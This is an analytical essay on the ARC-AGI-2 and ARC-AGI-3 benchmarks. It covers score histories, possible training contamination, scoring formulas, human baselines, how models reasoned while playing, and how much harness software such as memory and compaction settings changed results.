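| Later in December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
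| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The o3 in this table is the version OpenAI released in 2025. It used far less computing power than the preview that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so comparing the two scores exaggerates how much harder the new puzzles were. Still, a model that could reason well about grids in general should have scored more than 3%.

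*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems of every kind scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and interpreted this as a fundamental limit on their ability to combine rules. Its evidence went up to February 2026, and the best models have since closed most of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Weaker models still score much lower on the second test: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B drops from 87.5% to 42.4%, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 from 74.0% to 23.5%. The limit on these weaker models therefore does not apply to all systems of their kind.

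The contest and the commercial results table use different hidden puzzles. ARC Prize does not test commercial models on the fully private set, so their scores come from the semi-private set, which has been sent through company servers since 2025. The table has 38 entries with an ARC-AGI-2 score between June and November 2026 alone. The results cannot rule out that some semi-private puzzles entered training data, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

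### Weakening a private test without a leak

A hidden test can lose its value even if nobody sees the questions. The private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same from 2019 on, and over four competitions the organisers reported about 10,000 scores on them to contestants. Each score reveals a little about the puzzles, so a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will slowly fit its system to puzzles it has never seen. ARC Prize therefore made two hidden sets for ARC-AGI-2, one for scores during the contest and one for the final ranking.

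An AI company can go much further using only public material. In the training loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, a model invents millions of puzzles in the style of the published ones and trains on its own verified solutions. This works well for grid puzzles because a program can check the answers exactly.

The method relies on the public and hidden puzzles being similar. If both draw on the same stock of concepts, a few million invented puzzles will include something close to nearly every hidden one. During the test, the model mostly has to recognise the kind of puzzle and follow a line of reasoning that worked before. This resembles the lookup table in Chollet's theory, except that it stores whole patterns of reasoning instead of answers. The result is domain-specific overfitting, in which the developer prepares the system for one test's general type of question and its score rises there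 without a matching rise elsewhere.

NVARC used large numbers of synthetic puzzles and still failed on three-quarters of the private puzzles, which suggests that synthetic puzzles do not guarantee success. But frontier models are far larger and can reason for much longer, so they might score higher with the same training. Measuring how much the synthetic puzzles contribute would require training two otherwise identical large models, one with the puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores.

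### The colour code

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that dense training of this kind, accidental or deliberate, has already affected scores on both tests. Its published evidence comes from checking Google's Gemini 3. Language models receive the puzzle grids as rows of digits, while people see each digit on screen as a colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours the benchmark assigns to those digits.

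Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so Gemini must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the layout of the digits. ARC Prize calls this a strong sign that its training included plenty of ARC data.

By then the public puzzles had been online for six years, along with hundreds of contest programs, viewing tools and collections of imitation puzzles. Any model trained on a wide scrape of the web would probably have come across the colour code. But a model could have learned the code without practising on millions of synthetic puzzles or seeing any of the hidden ones.

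It is also unclear from the code how much the familiarity helped. Colour names might make it easier for the model to keep track of shapes, or they might not, and ARC Prize admits that it cannot quantify the effect. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and retesting the model would measure only the benefit of recognising the format, since a model that had practised the underlying rules could still apply them to new symbols. The observation also concerns a single family of models, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI's later systems reached 92% and more.

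### Does reasoning depend on knowledge of the domain?

ARC Prize takes these results as support for its view that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to what the model knows. In this view, AI reasoning works reliably where training covers the domain well and a program can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* says that language models are still "bound to task-specific training", but that they now learn patterns of reasoning specific to the task, while earlier models learned the task data itself.

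As support, Chollet and colleagues note that in 2025 AI systems made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and solved every problem at the ICPC, a university programming contest. All three domains have plenty of training material and answers that are easy to check.

This pattern fits the claim, but it has other explanations. Companies concentrate their training on subjects with checkable answers because training works best there. Success in those subjects is also easier to measure, so good reasoning about vaguer subjects might not appear in any table of results. The contrast with people is also too sharp, because human reasoning depends on knowledge too, though perhaps on less of it. No one solves olympiad problems without years of mathematics, and a clever person who knows no chemistry will not get far planning a synthesis.

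The opposite reading is that the scores show models solving new problems. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, and the solver has to find it from a few examples and get every cell right. On this reading, a model that succeeds on more than nine in ten puzzles has worked out something new each time, whatever it practised on before. People who take a reasoning test also have years of practice with patterns, and nobody dismisses their answers as memory for that reason.

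Models without reasoning were also trained on the public puzzles and discussions of them, yet they scored poorly, which supports this reading. Scores rose when systems began to search, retrain on the examples or reason at length, all ways of adapting to the puzzle at hand. ARC Prize partly agrees. It credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and says they can adapt to tasks at some distance from what they learned in training.

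But the need for reasoning does not show that a model is discovering new rules. A model that has practised millions of similar puzzles may also need a long chain of thought to carry out a procedure it already knows. From outside, this can look just like discovering the rule afresh, and the final score is the same.

ARC Prize now attributes high scores on ARC-AGI-1 partly to the models' knowledge of the domain. This conflicts with *ARC-AGI-3*, which says that no prior knowledge or learned tricks help with the test. If that were true, high scores could only come from adaptation. The foundation's explanation means that preparation does help, and that the test never blocked it as fully as its designers hoped. Contest entries had suggested this since 2020, when hand-written operations solved almost half of the private puzzles.

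The two readings are partly compatible. Success on the hidden puzzles is strong evidence that current models can find rules nobody gave them, without preparation for each puzzle, at least within a kind of task they know well. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle new kinds of task, because the developers had years to study this one and strong reasons to train for it. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, which counts the developers' knowledge as the system's own, the task had lost much of its novelty by the time scores passed 90%.

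ARC Prize now holds that a benchmark's hidden tasks should differ in kind from its published ones, so that practising on the public examples prepares a system for less of the test. Its next benchmark keeps the coloured grids but replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal.

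## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible moves. Nobody tells her what the moves do or how to win. In one game, cd82, one move turns a container and another dips it in paint. She has to discover both effects, notice a target in the top-left corner, and work out that she should turn and dip the container until she has copied the target.

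The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make the benchmark, which it released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The 135 games use 16 colours, and players have at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. As in the grid puzzles, the designers assume only knowledge they take to be innate, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also name the games with meaningless codes, because a real title could give away the aim.

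Unlike a grid puzzle, which gives all the evidence at the start, these games require the player to find it by acting.

### Keeping the games unfamiliar

ARC Prize published only 25 of the games, as a demonstration, because the public and hidden puzzles in its earlier grid tests had been too alike. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones for both people and machines, and few of their mechanics (the rules that govern how things in a game behave) appear in the public games.

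The foundation's official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves but is useless on any other game.

Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the studio's earlier ones. As a practical check, the developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Like Chollet's formula, this check uses program length to measure shared information.

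The 50% threshold is very lenient, though. A program that solves both games also solves the more complicated one, so it must be at least as long as that game's shortest solution, which is at least half the combined length of the two separate solutions. Suppose two games each need 1,000 lines of code and share 900 of them. One program for both takes 1,100 lines, only 45% less than 2,000, so the pair passes. The check catches near-duplicates, but the variety of the games depends mostly on the designers' judgement.

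### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores a model on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes at no cost to its score. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished it. The score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

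where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the model took. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it earns 25%. If it needs 100, it earns 1%. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless.

The foundation's April 2026 paper is inconsistent about the maximum level score. Its text gives 115%, but its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* matches the text, capping the level score itself at 115%.

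Later levels count for more. With $n$ levels, the score for a game is

$$E = \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

An unfinished level scores zero. A second rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels the model completed, so speed on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones. The overall score is the average over all games. ARC Prize's own examples use a game with five levels, where the weights add up to 15:

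| How the model plays | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels at human pace, then stuck | (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 | 40% |
| All five levels with twice the human's actions | 15 × 0.25 ÷ 15 | 25% |
| Four levels at human pace, the fifth with twice the actions | (10 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 | 75% |
| Four levels fast enough for 115%, the fifth with twice the actions | (11.5 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 | 85% |

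A model that finishes a game slowly can therefore score lower than one that never finishes it. But ARC Prize has found that frontier models generally play at about human pace once they work out the rules, so low scores are mostly due to unfinished levels.

To limit costs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on an early level also can't attempt the later ones, which count for most of the score. The rule could therefore lower the score of a model that starts slowly and then learns fast.

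Scoring was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best human player on each level and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, however well someone played afterwards. Also, a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. ARC Prize also issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games.

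### What "humans solve 100%" means

As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% means only that at least two people finished each game. Usually about ten people tried each one. The studio tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, and if fewer than two people finished a game, the studio sent it back to the developer.

All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the hidden games are harder.

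OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had a motive to lower the human figure, since its own model had just done badly, but the estimate is plausible given the completion rate. People who don't finish a game still get credit for the levels they complete. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts human scores reliably above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with so many unfinished games.

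In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. This criticism is fair for the headline figure. But a model gets substantial credit for finishing part of a game, and the baseline is now the median finisher, so momom2 goes too far in saying that the score is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. However, the cap hides most of any advantage that a model has over people.

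The human results probably also understate what people can do. Testers were paid a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games on average. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many testers may simply have moved on.

Counting actions favours the models because they can reason at length before each move without losing points. People often learn fastest by pressing a key to see what happens, and their $5 bonus did not depend on using few moves. However, the baseline is harder to match because it leaves out everyone who failed a level. If only two testers completed a level, the slower one sets the baseline, so a model that matches it has done better than most of the people who tried the game.

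### Scores under the same conditions

For its main comparison, ARC Prize gives every model the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should win, and no tools. The model's written reply carries over to the next turn, but its private reasoning does not. These are the best results on the semi-private games as the record rose:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
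| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at its "High" reasoning setting, so the model might have scored differently at its maximum setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's run at about $26,000, or $475 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost the foundation about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

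In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score belongs in the table only if it came from the same minimal set-up as the other scores there, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the common set-up, well below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Astra scored 62.7%, above that estimate, on harder games, so it probably did better than the average tester would have.

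Luck is unlikely to explain scores this high. In a 2025 preview contest, a small neural network called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which moves changed the picture and trying as many of them as possible. For the full benchmark, the studio's standard was that random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some allowance for the easy first levels. The scoring also penalises long searches.

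### What the models wrote while playing

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. Both had done poorly on the semi-private games, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what a move did but did not work out how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined these into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero.

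The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were the arcade game Breakout. Elsewhere the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, then wasted moves testing those games' rules. Here prior knowledge made the models worse at learning something new. People make such comparisons too, and a wrong first guess does little harm if the player drops it when the evidence contradicts it.

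A model could win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions based on the mistaken premise that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but did not commit to it. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect that the game depends on, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Frogger.

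Some of this indecision may result from how the models were tested. GPT-5.5's explanations come from a special analysis mode because its scored runs did not return any reasoning. OpenAI also points out that the common set-up discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to interpret the game again each time. Without a record of why it chose a theory, a model could easily look indecisive.

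Later models kept better notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 turned the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra made up a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms identified by colour number. In wa30, it used a single line to record the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With these notes, the models kept the rules and the plan available from one move to the next, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do.

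ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run in which Astra could keep its private reasoning between moves, not from the run that scored 62.7%. They still contradict ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need much more exploration than people even when it won.

Astra needed little experience within each game, but Chollet's formula also counts relevant knowledge brought from training, which the number of actions does not show. The examples of Astra's notation come from two public games, and ARC Prize has released human recordings of both, so Astra could have seen them in training. Its score on the hidden games is better evidence that it can learn something new.

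### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three entries that led the annual contest at the end of June. Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, in which a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, treats each game as a programming problem and studies it by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools, and attributed its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image as well as text.

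An entrant called Reki came second with a system that gives Google's Gemma-4-31B pictures of the board and prompts it for up to four moves at a time. Its developer built in some knowledge, including fixed rules for exploring that steer its clicks towards small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad took third place with a similar system that could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but his best run had both of these features switched off.

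The winner of the 2020 contest wrote the grid operations himself. The leading entries of 2026 left much more to a general model, though their developers still decided how to present the board to it and what information it would retain. Murad also found that results on the public games predicted his leaderboard position poorly. This would be expected if the hidden games differ from the public ones, and it makes the public games less useful for tuning a system.

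### Practice on similar games

Keeping the games hidden prevents models from memorising solutions, as long as nobody leaks the games. Lukas Donkers, one of their developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI labs could train on the hidden games if they got out. Even without a leak, a company could train its model on imitations, as with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but it cannot fully enforce this because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

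Such preparation would be practical. The ARC Prize Foundation has published its game engine, which it says can run on a developer's own computer at more than 2,000 frames per second. A company could have a model write many new games for the engine. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement.

Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle made of common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the kind of puzzle or guessed well, rather than discovered the rules by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it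 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on genre-specific data.

Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although Opus 5 did far better overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

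Both explanations are probably partly right. Opus 5 improved on a private test its developers could not access, and targeted practice on ARC-AGI-3's format alone would not easily explain that. But it improved most on ARC-AGI-3, the famous benchmark that developers had the strongest reason to train for. The Witness results cover few games and concern Opus 5, so they show little about how Astra reached 62.7%.

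Even a model that had practised on thousands of imitation games would have to find out which rules applied in a new one. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it can learn a small, unfamiliar game from its own moves. GPT-5.5 could hardly do this under the same conditions. The score is weaker evidence that Astra could learn an unfamiliar kind of task equally well.

### Closed worlds and robustness

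ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove that a system was. Every game in the benchmark has a fixed goal that the player can reach with a few controls, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas at work the goal may change halfway through or a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

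Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of large language models, has repeatedly asked whether AI systems are robust, meaning whether they can reliably apply what they know when circumstances change. Games with fixed rules and no random events can test only part of that ability. TecStudio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra mentions both the model's perfect score and users' complaints about its failures, though complaints alone do not show how often a model fails.

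Astra's results in the common set-up were uneven too. It scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at "low", but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the written reply, which the test preserves. When Astra could use OpenAI's memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so much of the unevenness came from the software around the model.

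## The same model with different software around it

Researchers measure how much of a score comes from the harness by running the same model with different software around it and comparing the scores.

A harness can raise a model's score by solving part of the task for it or by giving it help that applies to many tasks. For example, an engineer who has played cd82, the ARC-AGI-3 game with the container and the paint, could add an instruction to look for the target in the top-left corner. The model would then do better at cd82 and at little else. The engineer could instead add a file that records every move and its result. This would help in any game long enough for the model to lose track of how it began, but the model would still have to work out the rules.

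Either task knowledge or a general memory in the harness could raise the score on cd82. To find out which did, researchers run the finished harness on tasks its builders never saw, where a general memory should still help but task knowledge should not.

### The Duke harness

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University concentrated on memory. Each board has 4,096 cells, so a model that keeps every board in its input soon runs out of room. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves and extract the relevant parts. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take.

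The foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's on a version of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without Duke's harness.

ARC Prize infers from tr87 that Opus 4.6 could already read the boards and send its moves correctly but lacked a strategy, which people then supplied by hand. On this reading, the harness contains its designers' skill, much as Deep Blue's chips contained its engineers' knowledge of chess, and bp35 shows that this skill has limits. ARC Prize therefore kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

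The results on the two games support this reading less well than ARC Prize suggests. The researchers worked on three other games, so both tr87 and bp35 were new to them. The gains carried over to tr87, contrary to ARC Prize's conclusion that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. Only two of the fourteen people who tried bp35 finished it, so Opus 4.6 may have failed because the game is hard, not because the harness suited other games.

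*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Duke team, tests a very simple version of the idea. After every move, the harness adds an entry to a text file recording the move, the model's plan, the score and the resulting board. The model searches the file with code, and the prompt is about 30 lines long. The baseline was the same coding agent without the log, with the same tools and the freedom to keep its own notes. Across several frontier models, the log added an average of 18.0 percentage points on the public games. It helped most in games where the current board does not show how things work. In g50t, for example, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player needs to know that path.

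A rival harness, WorldModeler, gives the model about 600 lines of instructions for writing and updating a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, a small improvement over the 41.2% scored with the plain log, and it used 5.8 times as many tokens.

The log also helped on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes much longer to play and whose rules a model probably knows from training. When the agent kept its log from one attempt to the next, it scored up to 2.2 times as much as the agent without a log. Anyone could study the public ARC-AGI-3 games by then, so familiarity might explain part of the gain there. The gain on NetHack makes it much more likely that the log works as general memory.

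Two self-reported harness results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* weakly support the same conclusion. An agent that keeps confirmed knowledge in a memory file scored 43.9% on the public games for $1,406. Another agent, with nine skills that its developers extracted from competition logs, scored 12.3% for $5,300. The two may have used different models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the skills.

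### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3 and blamed much of it on forgetting. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit holds only about 42 boards, so in a long game Sol also lost the record of its early moves.

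OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). With both changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it used a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer repeated the same thinking. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six.

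Neither setting contains anything about the games, and OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. There is therefore a good case that the standard score understated what Sol could do, although OpenAI ran the test itself and reported results only for the public games.

The result is not comparable to Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, because Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, which are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares the two directly. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had kept that proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. This estimate is crude because the proportion might not hold, but it shows that the ranking could easily reverse.

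### Two runs of GPT-6 Astra

The cleanest comparison came in September 2026, when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI had recommended, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
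|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and finished about 3.7 times faster.

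With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Such a run should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. This is a guess, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately and OpenAI's July figures give only their combined effect.

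Many reports compare Astra's 99.9%, an adapter score, with Sol's 7.8%, a standard one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the live version gave it as 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the score for the "max" run and 99.9% for the "high" run, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher-scoring run. The choice makes little difference, since the worst of the six adapter runs scored 96.7%.

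With the same weights, Astra learned nearly all the games it had failed in the Standard harness once the software preserved what it had found, so those failures do not show that it was unable to learn them. But OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in conditions it has practised less. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dependence on the set-up it trained in. This is hard to separate from the effect of losing the reasoning itself, because a person who forgot her own reasoning after every move would presumably play badly too.

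### What counts as preparing for the test

ARC Prize tries to keep two kinds of preparation out of its official scores. The first is task-specific overfitting, in which developers use their knowledge of particular games to build or train a system and then score it on those same games. The second is domain-specific overfitting, which here would mean training a system on thousands of imitation games or writing strategies for such games into the harness. ARC Prize counts even hand-picking the tools as this kind of preparation. Synthetic puzzles posed the same risk for the earlier grid tests.

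To avoid both, the foundation chose its minimal set-up for the official scores. It compared this to a person walking into the testing centre without a briefing, and argued that a future general AI should not need help designed for the task.

OpenAI objects that nobody can test a model by itself, because a score also depends on the prompt, the settings and the software that passes messages back and forth (the harness). In its view, using a harness that discards the model's reasoning is also a choice. The argument holds up well against the evidence from Astra, although OpenAI has a commercial reason to make it, since it goes on to recommend its own newer programming interface to developers.

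In reply to OpenAI, François Chollet said that companies may not use software made to solve ARC-AGI-3 or software that contains knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. They may use general settings if they did not develop them for the benchmark and every user of their interface can switch them on. He conceded that companies will then run under different settings, but thought this tolerable if they report the settings and the cost. The Decoder takes this as an admission that the official score had put Sol at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes both harness results and labels them.

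Under Chollet's rule, OpenAI's two settings and the Provider Adapter are fair. The original Duke harness is not, because its builders developed it on three of the games. The rule also excludes PRO-LONG because it grew out of work on ARC-AGI-3, even though it contains hardly any knowledge of the games. The rule considers both the origin and the contents of software, and an outsider can check origin more easily. But the contents matter more for judging whether a model depends on human preparation.

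ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so giving a model a programming environment, as PRO-LONG does, makes the comparison with people less fair. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves makes the comparison fairer, because the testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

A programming environment can still reveal a lot about the model. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG on tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for the combat rules and one to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are as specific to the game as anything an engineer might have put into a harness, but Astra wrote them after encountering the game, and the harness supplied only the means to write and run them.

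Rules about harnesses can't reveal whether a model was prepared for the games during training, because a model trained on imitation games would have that training in both harnesses. The Astra comparison shows what memory added to a given set of weights, but not how the model became so good at these games.

### Near-perfect scores with Opus 5

Two other developers have reported perfect or almost perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores with Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA reported 100% with Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a coding agent with long-term memory and a supervisor program that redirects it when it gets stuck. Strands Agents reported almost the same score for its open-source toolkit in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

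NVIDIA and Strands Agents both compare their result with Opus 5's official 30%, but the official run used the 55 semi-private games, while NVIDIA's agent played the 25 public ones. Strands Agents does not name its set, but it reports 25 games, which matches the size of the public set and of neither hidden set. NVIDIA also ran Opus 5 at a different reasoning setting, and warns that the gap does not measure what AVO contributed. Measuring that would require running Opus 5 on the same games with and without the harness, and neither developer reports such a test.

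NVIDIA stresses that it first used AVO for a different task, speeding up code for its graphics chips over seven days. That is reasonable evidence that the agent's core is general. The part that connects it to the games is not general, because NVIDIA took several elements from VISTA, another harness for ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents describes its harness as the one developers use in production, but its published code includes a runner for ARC-AGI-3's boards and moves and uses tools from PRO-LONG. Under Chollet's rule, neither result belongs with the official scores. Both results also come from games that anyone could study beforehand.

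They are still informative about Opus 5. NVIDIA notes that VISTA also completed all 183 public levels with that model. Since several different set-ups got the model through every level, the details of any one probably matter less than what they share, a way of keeping track of the game. These results don't show how Opus 5 would do on the hidden games with the same help.

### Harnesses that improve themselves

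In all these cases people wrote the harness, but in 2026 several projects had a model do it. The model runs a batch of tasks, reads the records of what went wrong, edits the harness's prompts and code, and tries again, while its weights stay the same. Preparation then takes less human work, but as with human tuning, the edits may help only with the tasks that prompted them. The better experiments therefore test the harness on tasks that weren't used to edit it.

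| Harness and test | Model | Tasks used for improvement | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 54.0% → 63.0% | 51.6% → 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 54.0% → 66.0% | 51.6% → 60.4% |
| DarwinX, TerminalWorld | Opus 4.8 | 50.5% → 100% | 61.0% → 68.3% |
| DarwinX, WebArena-Infinity | GPT-5.5 | 19.7% → 38.4% (intermediate version) | 43.5% → 93.0% |
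| Multi-task harness, average of five tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 55.7% → 60.6% |

The first two rows come from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). *HARNESS COMPASS* used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to improve the harness, and kept 450 for testing. AHE, an earlier method, gained 9 points on the first 50 tasks and 3.1 on the others, so about a third of the gain carried over. With HarnessCompass, nearly three-quarters of the gain carried over.

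HarnessCompass checks every proposed edit with a "generalization gate". An edit may not name a particular task, test or private function, and it must include a principle and the conditions under which it applies. For example, the gate would reject an instruction to make one named piece of code accept another format, but it would allow advice to fix a shared component when it passes a wrong value to several places.

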